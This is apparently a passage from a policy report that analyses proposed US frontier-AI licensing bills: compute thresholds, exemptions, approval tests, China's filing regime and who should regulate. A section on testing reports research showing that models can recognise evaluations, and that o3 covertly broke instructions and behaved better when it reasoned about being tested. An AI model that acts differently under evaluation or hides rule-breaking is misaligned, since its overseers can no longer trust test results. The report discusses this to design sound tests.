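A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. The calculation for a run at the threshold is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a round figure, the run costs about $139 million. This assumes that Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, runs at roughly 40% of its advertised maximum speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a newer chip did twice the work and rented for $3 an hour, the cost would be about $104 million. If the H100 did only half as much work as assumed, the cost would be $278 million. The estimate is good enough to show who can afford such a run, but a statute shouldn't depend on it.

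S.B. 1047 did depend on prices. Under its two tests, the 69-million-hour run would have fallen outside the law at a rental price below $1.44 an hour, because it would have cost less than $100 million, even though the model would have been just as capable.

The $139 million leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the many smaller experiments a developer needs to design the big one. A company starting from nothing would need several times as much. A cloud company may also refuse to rent so many chips to a customer it doesn't know.

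Better training methods matter more for the threshold than chip prices do, because they change how many operations a given ability requires and not just what those operations cost. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests of AI models into one scale and uses it to estimate these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would after two years need a thirty-sixth of the original computation to build an equally capable model, or about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of $3.9 million.

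Estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found a threefold yearly gain, using 2012 to 2023 data on pretraining alone, the first and usually largest stage of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages, and estimated a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold. The table applies each rate for two years to a model that first took 10^26 operations to train.

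| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Cost at today's assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $540,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

The highest figures are probably too high for this purpose. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached, and some early models used an unusually large amount of computation for what they could do, which makes their successors look unusually efficient. A small company may also not know the methods that leading developers have good reason to keep secret. But even at the threefold rate, the computation needed to train a model falls almost to the European threshold in two years, and at the sixfold rate it reaches the threshold in about 15 months.

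A $4 million model in 2028 would match the best models of 2026 but be far worse than the best models of 2028. By then defenders may have repaired the software flaws it can find, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon would remain about as dangerous as before, unless somebody had developed a vaccine or restricted the materials.

### Too high for the frontier, too low for universities

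The 10^26 threshold was already missing strong models in 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the totals include the later stages of training.

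Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that training Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have taken enough computation to cross the threshold. If so, Anthropic would be a frontier developer under FRONTIER, but its safety framework would have to cover only "each frontier model", so a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could stay outside it. A competitor that never crossed the threshold would have no duties, even if its model was just as good.

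The obvious response is to lower the threshold. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October set it at 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million by the calculation above. David Sacks objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). "Most" would be an exaggeration today, since few start-ups spend $14 million on a single training run. But Sacks was talking about the future, and falling chip prices will make 10^25 operations affordable to many more companies.

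Lowering the threshold once would not be enough, either. If a legislature accepted the sixfold estimate, it would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to about 7.7 × 10^22 by December 2030 to keep covering models as capable as those of December 2026. At the assumed price, a run of that size costs about $107,000, which a professor could pay for with an ordinary research grant.

Universities are far below the current threshold. A research group with eight of the chips in the calculation would need about 990 years to perform 10^26 operations. Academic projects with access to a national supercomputer can do much more. In September 2025 the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion word-pieces. That training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which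 would cost almost $9 million at the assumed price. This is a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold but almost two-thirds of the European threshold of 10^25, which a somewhat larger successor would pass.

A low threshold is a greater risk to the eight-chip group than to the Swiss, because the group probably has no lawyer and could reach 7.7 × 10^22 operations in about nine months.

California may go further and drop the minimum size for some rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends state standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. If "all" includes everyone who sells anything with AI in it, a two-person start-up would need an outside tester before releasing its first product. The legislature would have to decide whether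 to include all these companies or only those that S.B. 53 already covers.

Money thresholds protect universities and start-ups better, as long as they measure spending on AI rather than total revenue. Many universities have more than $500 million in annual revenue from tuition, grants and hospitals, so S.B. 53 could treat them as large developers if they trained a big enough model. FRONTIER's test of AI spending would exempt them, since no university is likely to spend $1 billion on developing AI in three years.

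But a spending test can miss a dangerous company early in its growth. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2023, when it spent $433 million on computing, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, about as much as FRONTIER's top tier requires over three years, although some of that went on serving customers, which the bill does not count.

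### Measuring ability instead of size

A capability threshold avoids these problems by covering models that can do something dangerous, however cheaply their developers made them. But somebody has to decide which capabilities count. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, combines size tests with a requirement that the company control a system with frontier capabilities. The size tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 AI staff and training above 10^26 operations, and a commission could adjust the number of operations. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on fiscal matters, described a similar measure in which the commission would define the capability threshold, so the same people would decide who is covered and how to regulate them.

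The June executive order works this way too, with a classified test and an intelligence official who decides which models it covers. A company can count for itself that it has used 6 × 10^25 operations, but if coverage depends on a secret test, it has to ask an official, who can choose not to help.

A published test would leave less discretion. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a capability threshold works better for a license to release a model or use it internally than for a license to begin training.

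Pretraining loss might be a compromise. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. These limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide who needs a license. Developers can also forecast loss before a run, so a loss threshold could apply earlier than an ordinary capability test.

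Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for a limit and would need to be combined with other measures. The main problem for a licensing law is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could differ enormously in their ability to break into a computer. Loss also depends on which text the model has to predict. An agency would have to choose that text, keep it secret so that nobody trained on it, and prevent its staff from leaking it to friends.

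The best available design probably uses two steps. A developer whose model passes a fairly low computation threshold, such as 10^25 operations, would only have to run a published test and report the score. The developer would need a license only if the model showed one of a short list of dangerous abilities. A university with a harmless model would lose a few days, while the developer of a cheap model that could break into hospital networks would still need a license. The law should say that a developer with a passing score can proceed without waiting for a reply, or the first step will become a license requirement for everybody.

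Counting operations also leaves some room for argument. FRONTIER adds up the original training run and later changes to the model, but it does not specify whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data or to train a larger model that the new one imitates. An official could count these for Larkspur but not for a friend's company. A model that starts at 9 × 10^25 operations may also pass 10^26 through updates after its release. A licensing law must specify whether the developer then has to withdraw the model or can keep selling it while the agency considers the application.

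### Exempting research

Universities mostly work with models that someone else has trained. Suppose a professor downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, spends $500 fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples) to read medical notes, and posts the result for other hospitals. S. 5616 defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes" a covered model. Its definitions set no minimum and made no exception for research, so the professor would have had to run the federal test and notify the government before posting the model.

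FRONTIER is ambiguous here. It counts "the original training run" together with later fine-tuning, so the professor's model is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer must have trained the model using enough computation, which suggests that only the professor's own $500 of computation should count. The bill should make this explicit. S.B. 1047 was clearer. It covered a fine-tuned model only if the extra training cost more than $10 million and passed a separate computation threshold. That rule protects nearly every university and start-up without requiring an official's approval.

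A broader exemption could cover research in general. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers while they were doing academic research. The EU's law exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. These exemptions help the Swiss project during training, but may end when the university offers its model to the public. They don't cover independent researchers or nonprofit laboratories that aren't universities.

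An official could attack an exemption for university research by disputing whether a project counts as research. Many academic projects use chips donated by companies, and professors often start companies. If the law makes a university apply for a certificate each year, a hostile office can delay the certificate or call the project commercial. Requiring the university to be "accredited" also gives the government some influence, because the federal Department of Education recognizes the bodies that accredit universities. The exemption would be safer if it applied automatically to projects that met its conditions, with the university only filing a notice. To remove it, the agency should have to show that a particular fact in the notice was false.

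A company might abuse the exemption by paying a university to train its model. Congress could prevent this by making whoever controls the release responsible for the license. It should also require exempt laboratories to protect the weights of a dangerous model, because a stolen model is just as dangerous when it comes from a university.

FRONTIER also helps outside researchers, because giving a third party access to a model does not count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. A similar clause in a licensing law would let Larkspur send an unreleased model to university testers before it had permission to sell the model. The clause should also cover testers the developer did not choose, or companies will invite only those unlikely to criticize them.

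### Exempting small developers and open weights

An exemption for small developers can work almost automatically, because accountants already measure revenue and spending. It spares a start-up from paying lawyers before it has customers. An official who wanted to withhold it would probably dispute the accounts, for example by claiming that a large investor controls the company and that their revenues should be combined. Free computing is also likely to cause disputes. FRONTIER counts "amounts paid or incurred", so a start-up that received $1 billion worth of chip time as a gift might count as having spent nothing. S.B. 1047 used the market price of cloud computing instead, which would treat that start-up the same as a company that paid for the chip time.

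Small developers also need time to adjust when they grow. FRONTIER gives a new large developer 90 days to publish its framework. Under a licensing law without such a period, a start-up could cross the threshold during a training run and have to stop while its application waited behind those of much larger companies.

Open weights are the hardest case. S. 5616 counted "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model" as deployment, so the publisher would have faced the same test as a company selling access. FRONTIER lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Both provisions make sense for safety, since users can remove a published model's safeguards.

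Exempting open models would protect their publishers, along with the universities and start-ups that build on them. But it would also let any developer that expected a refusal avoid the law by publishing its model's weights, and a mistaken release could not be undone. A better rule would require the publisher of a dangerous model to get permission and exempt the people who later download it, unless their spending on further training crosses a separate threshold.

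If Congress exempts open models anyway, it will have to define "open". Some publishers forbid certain uses of their models or require very large companies to get separate permission, and programmers disagree about whether such models are open source. An official could use that disagreement to deny Larkspur the exemption while accepting nearly identical terms from a competitor. Revoking an exemption would have little effect once the weights were public, but the official could still threaten Larkspur over its next model or warn the websites that host the files.

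## Writing the approval test: vague and checkable criteria

To get a license, a developer must pass an approval test, which is a standard for its model or its safety practices. If the law requires an official to approve models that are "safe", the official can refuse almost anything, because nobody can prove that a capable model will never hurt anyone. But refusing a model that scored 12 would plainly be unlawful if the law required approval of every model that scores below 20 on a published test of dangerous abilities. The bills fall between these extremes, and small differences in wording often determine how much discretion the official has.

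Suppose Larkspur has finished a model that is very good at programming and fairly good at biology. Its safeguards stop most misuse but not all. The official reviewing Larkspur's application has watched its founder mock the president on television and would like a reason to reject it.

### S. 5616: five dangers and a scoring guide

S. 5616, as the U.S. Senate received it, gives this official the least discretion. The bill forbids the under secretary to require tests for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The official cannot prohibit Larkspur's model on the grounds that it is biased, spreads rumors or will put people out of work.

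The under secretary would also have to write "standardized rubrics", scoring guides for judging whether a model has sufficient safeguards. If Larkspur failed with answers that had earned a competitor a pass, the two score sheets would be good evidence of unfair treatment. But the bill doesn't specify how precise the rubrics must be. Under one rubric, reviewers could count how many of 500 dangerous requests the model answers. Under another, they could grade the safeguards as strong, adequate or weak, which would bring back most of the discretion the rubric was supposed to remove. The under secretary would have to send the rubrics to Congress but would not have to publish them.

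A hostile official would probably rely on the words "insufficiently mitigated" and "cyber". Any model that writes good code can help an intruder a little, and the bill does not specify how much help is too much. Larkspur's best reply is that the risk must be "to national security", so help with defacing a small business's website should not count.

The bill compares each model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. It does not specify that person's expertise, though a model might help a novice enormously and a professional virologist hardly at all. The baseline also excludes help from covered models already on the market. In June 2026, Anthropic's main defense of Fable 5 was that other models could find the same software flaws. Under S. 5616, that defense would work only if those other models had used 10^26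 operations or fewer.

There is a good reason to leave out competitors' models, because otherwise the developers of two dangerous models could each use the other's model as an excuse. But the bill also lets an official act against only one of them, which is unfair. The under secretary "may" open a review and "may" prohibit a model that fails, so he or she could block Larkspur and never examine a friend's model. Changing both words to "shall" would remove that choice, but the office would then need enough staff to review every model.

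### FRONTIER: benefits weighed against catastrophe

The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives takes nearly the opposite approach. Its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Larkspur would face this standard only through its auditor, and only if it were a very large developer. But Congress could easily copy the definition into a law that lets officials refuse approval.

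Suppose everyone expects Larkspur's model to bring benefits worth $3 billion. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected damage is $5 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a disaster that has never happened, so the official can pick whichever one gives the result they want.

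The benefits are just as easy to adjust. The official could count everything that customers will do with a friend's model, but count only Larkspur's improvement over models already on sale, which might be small. The bill does not specify which method to use.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much tighter. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Larkspur's official therefore could not cite rude answers about the president and would have to argue that one of the listed disasters was foreseeable.

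The emergency power has a different test, and its wording contains a mistake. An order requires a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, the test is met if the *risk* exists today, even if the disaster could not happen for years. A model that had been on sale for months could qualify. Drafters should instead require a substantial likelihood that the deaths or damage will occur within a stated period.

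Before making an emergency finding, the Secretary must also apply any relevant methods that the Secretary "has published". This duty helps Larkspur only if the Secretary has published some, and a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to. The bill should set a deadline for publishing these methods.

FRONTIER's standard for its middle tier is more checkable, because an auditor can compare the promises in a developer's framework with its records. For the top tier, judging what FAI, the think tank where King works, calls the "ultimate adequacy" of a developer's safety practices requires an opinion about how much safety is enough. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the sponsors' summary, describes the under secretary's authority to make rules as "narrow", but those rules would set the minimum requirements for assessments and so determine much of what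 counts as adequate in practice.

### SAFE and MONITOR: standards that come later

The SAFE draft would require models to meet government safety standards. In the release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy promised developers "clear rules", and Jacobs said the bill would adapt as the technology changed. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict, because even a very clear rule could change a month before Larkspur applies.

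An advantage of moving the details from the statute to a regulator's standards is that an official who writes a general standard may not know who will later fail it, and competitors will object if it is absurd. The danger is that a standard could look general but exclude only one company. If Larkspur is the only leading developer that publishes its weights, a requirement to be able to recall every copy of a model would exclude Larkspur without naming it.

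The separate blocking power that Hashim and colleagues describe needs its own test. The standards do little to protect Larkspur if it meets all of them and the Secretary can still block its model as unacceptably dangerous. The final text could require the Secretary to identify a danger that the standards missed, describe the evidence, and then test competing models for the same danger.

MONITOR requires approval for every advanced model, so the most important wording in its test is whether the regulator "may" or "shall" approve a model that meets the standards. With "may," the regulator could refuse Larkspur even if its model passed, whereas "shall" would require any refusal to rest on a standard that Larkspur failed. An amendment should also limit the regulator to standards published before the application arrived, except when it is addressing a danger that nobody knew about then.

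| Text | Words on which the official could rest a refusal | Words that would stop the official |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | "insufficiently mitigated"; "cyber"; "may" | The list of five risks; "standardized rubrics"; "to national security" |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | "anticipated benefits"; "foreseeable and material" | More than 50 people or $1 billion; "single incident" |
| SAFE draft | "meaningful human oversight"; any power to block a danger as unacceptable | Standards with published pass marks |
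| MONITOR | "may approve", if the final text uses it | "shall approve", with standards published in advance |

### Why good tests are hard to write

Congress would have trouble replacing all these adjectives with a number, because researchers who measure the same danger in different ways can get very different answers.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts. An official could reasonably conclude from these results that o3 gave people dangerous new expertise.

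Active Site's *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) then tested whether such knowledge helps people at a laboratory bench. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI completed a set of core tasks related to making a virus, compared with nearly 7% of those without it. So few in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models may help more. Still, a law that asked only whether a model increases biological risk would let Larkspur's official rely on the exam and a friend's official rely on the trial.

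A standard for safeguards should fix in advance how much effort testers put into breaking them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. But the time its experts needed rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. If any successful attack counts as a failure, every developer fails and the official chooses whom to punish. A standard could instead require, for instance, that a team of a stated size with stated tools fail to find a general way around the safeguards in 40 hours.

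Random error gives a hostile official another way to reject a model that meets the standard. Suppose a model complies with 18% of dangerous requests of a certain kind, and the law allows up to 20%. If testers try 100 requests, the model will fail about a quarter of the time through bad luck. An official who can order three separate tests and count the worst result has nearly a 60% chance of getting a failure. With 1,000 requests, the chance of an unlucky failure in a single test falls to about 5%. The law should specify the sample size, the number of tests and how to combine the results.

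A more awkward problem is that models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 to stop covertly breaking its instructions. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that covert actions fell from 13% of trials to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. The *International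 AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, described models' ability to tell tests from real use as increasingly common.

If Larkspur's model passes, the official can say that it only behaved well because it recognized the test. Larkspur would find this almost impossible to disprove, but it may be true, so it would be foolish to ignore. A fair rule would make examiners check every applicant's model for the same specific evidence, such as written reasoning about being tested or different behavior in a more realistic version of the same task. Examiners could require further testing if they found such evidence, but they could not refuse a license on suspicion alone.

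Fixed tests also go out of date. The UK institute reports that models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. A task that once only an unusually dangerous model could complete may soon be possible for every model on the market. FRONTIER allows for this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verification organization's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. S. 5616 sets a deadline for designing its test but no schedule for replacing it.

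But an agency that can update the test can also change it just before Larkspur applies. The statute could let applicants use the version in force when they file a complete application, and require every revision to apply to all later applicants. If a revision responds to a newly discovered danger, the agency should also retest models already on sale. It can keep the exact questions secret to stop developers from training on them, as long as it publishes the subjects, method, pass mark and some sample questions.

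All of this takes staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. If the agency could not run a precise test in time, Larkspur would have to wait or rely on an official's willingness to make an exception.

### The case for broad standards

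Congress may leave a danger out of a narrow test, and S. 5616 shows how quickly this can happen. Its list of five risks covered the main fears of December 2024, but did not include a model escaping its developer's control, which FRONTIER listed in July 2026. Under S. 5616, officials could not require a test for that danger unless they could justify calling it a cyber risk.

Developers can also exploit precise limits. Anthropic's draft bill would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). FRONTIER has similar limits and counts each incident separately, so a model could help ten attackers kill 20 people each, 200 in total, without reaching the threshold.

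Vague standards work tolerably well where many cases have defined them. American courts have long applied a duty of "reasonable care", much like the one in the Senate draft that Stan described, and have defined it through thousands of cases. A licensing agency would have few applicants, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. The agency might go years without making enough decisions to show Larkspur what "reasonable" means, and each early decision would have an outsized effect.

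Another possibility is to test first and write the standard afterward. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Energy Department test for signs of weapons potential, self-replication and scheming, among other things, to give Congress evidence for later rules. The department would then recommend standards and licensing requirements based on the results. This should produce a better approval test, but until it is written, developers would have to cooperate without knowing what result the government will eventually consider acceptable.

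ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* combines a precise standard with a broad emergency power. A regulator would set public standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The government could use the emergency power to intervene against an imminent threat that those standards did not cover. This seems the better structure, because an official who wants to go beyond the published test has to admit it and explain the threat. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

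ARI would also prevent the regulator from lowering a standard it had already set. This would stop an administration from weakening the rules for a friend, but it would also make mistakes hard to fix. If the regulator sets a biology limit that turns out to measure nothing useful, developers could be stuck with it until the law expires. Congress could allow the regulator to replace a faulty test with one that provides at least as much protection, provided the regulator publishes the evidence.

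### Limits on growth must be shared out

With an ordinary pass-or-fail test, if ten developers meet the safety standard, all ten can get licenses. Approving Larkspur may draw some customers away from its competitors, but it doesn't prevent them from getting licenses too. If the government limits the total amount of AI development, however, any share it gives to one company is unavailable to the others.

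Proposals to slow AI could lead to such a limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. They argue that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The SAFE draft's limits on capability growth or inputs would apply to companies, but a regulator worried about the country's pace might set a national total and divide it among them.

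If the government allows 1.2 × 10^27 training operations in a year and six developers want them, an equal division gives each developer 2 × 10^26. An official would only have to decide who counts as a developer. A company could claim two shares by setting up two apparently separate subsidiaries, so FRONTIER's faulty definition of affiliates would be a poor basis for such a system.

A rule that lets every company grow at the same rate can preserve the leader's position without any official favoring it, because the same rate allows the leader a larger increase. Suppose the market leader used 4 × 10^26 operations last year and Larkspur used 10^26. If both may double their use every year, after three years the leader can use 32 × 10^26 and Larkspur 8 × 10^26. The gap between them would grow from 3 × 10^26 to 24 × 10^26.

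Auctions take the choice of winners away from officials. Developers bid for the right to perform a set number of operations, and the highest bids win. The government raises money, and the rights go to the companies that expect to earn the most from them. But the richest companies can outbid Larkspur, or buy rights they don't need so that competitors can't have them. It would help to cap how many rights each company can buy and to make unused rights expire. Officials could still rig the auction through the conditions for bidding, so Congress would need to write those conditions narrowly.

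In a case-by-case system, an agency compares applications and gives more to those it considers most deserving. This could reward a developer with unusually good safeguards or reserve some computation for medical research. But Larkspur should fear this arrangement most, because an official can favor another applicant without finding anything wrong with Larkspur's application. The official only has to find something slightly better in another application, which will nearly always be possible.

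The United States has faced all three problems in radio licensing. The Federal Communications Commission long compared competing applicants in hearings. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Ronald Coase recommended selling the rights to use radio frequencies instead, partly because the agency had no clear basis for choosing between applicants. Congress authorized lotteries in 1981 and auctions in 1993.

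If Congress wants a national total, it could divide half equally among developers and auction the rest. In the example, each of the six developers would get 10^26 operations free, and the government would sell the other 6 × 10^26. Limiting each buyer to 2 × 10^26 would prevent any developer from getting more than a quarter of the total. A common ceiling for every developer would be simpler where it is possible, because one company could reach it without using up another's allowance.

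Limits on capability need to be clearly defined as well as fairly allocated. Lorica asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would cover a programming assistant that improves a company's training software. The same question arises if the assistant also runs experiments and chooses the best result. An official could call this work ordinary engineering at one company and forbidden self-improvement at Larkspur. SAFE's requirement for "meaningful human oversight" has the same problem. A checkable version might require a named employee to approve every change to the training code before it runs.

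### China's test for political content

China already has an approval system in which political content is part of the test. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that harms the country's image, undermines national unity or encourages people to overturn the socialist system. They exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China.

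A service offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. In practice the filing works like a license, because the company can't launch until the authorities accept it. The company first tests its own model. It then sends the results, its keyword list and other documents to the provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national agency. Officials may also question the model themselves.

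The test is precise. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse every political question.

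Larkspur's model could do well on biology and cybersecurity and still fail because it gave an honest account of a forbidden subject. Scoring the test numerically would not prevent this, since somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable. If Congress wrote a precise test of a model's opinions, the test would make censorship more consistent, so a checkable test limits political gatekeeping only if it checks things unrelated to politics.

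The Chinese agency counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. So the system does not prevent a large industry from growing. The agency publishes the names of services that complete the filing but does not list those it refuses, so outsiders cannot calculate the refusal rate.

What is publicly known about refusals comes mostly from companies talking to reporters. In the Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model failed on the first attempt for reasons that were not clear. The company asked its peers, guessed what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Even though the test had numerical pass marks, the company had to guess because the agency did not explain its decision.

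Delay can also serve foreign policy. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plan by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China had stalled at the agency because of the trade conflict with the United States. If that account is correct, improving the model would not have ended the delay.

### The federal order against "woke AI"

The United States has a political test for selling certain models to the federal government, but no comparable test for releasing a model. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It governs federal purchasing of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

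Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

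A reviewer can check parts of this, because the order lets a company meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. But "neutral" is extremely hard to score. If the answer from Larkspur's model is that a president lost an election and the president disagrees, one reviewer may call the answer truthful and another may call it partisan. Naming DEI as an example of dogma also directs the reviewer to look for one side's bias first.

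Under the purchasing order, a hostile reviewer could cause Larkspur to lose its federal contracts, which might be worth a great deal, but Larkspur could still sell the same model to hospitals, newspapers and the president's opponents. If Congress copied the two principles into a licensing law, the same reviewer could keep the model from all of them. The law would also face an obvious First Amendment challenge.

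A licensing statute could rule this out by forbidding officials to consider the political views that a model expresses or that its owners hold. Such a clause needs an exception for dangerous information, so that adding a political slogan to instructions for making nerve gas would not protect them. The clause would not stop Larkspur's official from disguising a political objection as a cyber risk, but the official would then have to show a failing score on a test that competitors had also taken.

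## Choosing who decides: cabinet officials, independent agencies and private auditors

Someone has to apply the approval test, however precise it is. Congress could assign this to a cabinet secretary who answers to the president, a commission whose members serve fixed terms, or private auditors licensed by the government. Larkspur will want to know who pays the people judging its model and who can fire them.

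### What speaks for each design

A cabinet secretary can act fast. In June, Lutnick restricted two models with a single letter. The country may want an official with that power if a model already on sale is found to be able to break into hospital networks. Voters can also blame the president for the secretary's decisions, because the president chose the secretary. But the president can privately tell the secretary what to do about Larkspur, and can replace a secretary who refuses.

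A commission spreads the decision among several people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to one party. If the majority refused Larkspur's application for a bad reason, a dissenting member could publish the better argument, which would embarrass the majority and help Larkspur in court. But five people take longer to agree than one, and a commission with too many empty seats can't decide anything, so a president could stall every application by not nominating anyone.

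As Ball argued, private auditors can pay experts more than the government can. A developer with a slow auditor can also switch to another, though it may prefer a lenient one.

SAFE's sponsors want the government to do the testing. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's release. ARI and its allies argued similarly in their September letter that voluntary audits reach only as far as the companies allow. Both statements are about companies writing their own rules, but government testers would not protect Larkspur from a president who wanted a special rule for it.

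### Appointments, staff and money in the bills

S. 5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, has the most detailed rules for its regulator. The president would nominate the under secretary, who would need Senate confirmation and experience in national security, though not in AI. The section creating the job sets no term and no limit on dismissal, so the president could fire the under secretary at any time.

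Confirmation gives senators only one chance to reject a crony. If a confirmed under secretary resigned, the president could generally install an acting replacement for 210 days, and for longer while a nomination was pending.

The bill would also let the under secretary hire, pay and fire up to 50 people "without regard to title 5", the part of federal law that contains most civil service rules. This makes sense for hiring and pay, since an AI researcher will not wait months for a job at a fraction of the usual salary. The power to fire is harder to defend. Ordinary civil servants who have finished their probation can usually appeal a dismissal, but one of these 50 could be fired the day after giving Larkspur's model a passing score. Deleting the words "or removed" would keep the flexible pay and restore some protection against dismissal.

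Eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. These employees would have jobs to return to, which would make them harder to intimidate, although their home agencies answer to the same president.

The July FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives creates its under secretary in a single line of the definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, with no required qualifications and no Senate vote. The department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation, so the omission may be accidental. In the draft that preceded FRONTIER, the Secretary would have appointed the director of CAISI, who would have done much of this work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.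 A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) also let the Secretary choose the center's director, but required someone with suitable experience.

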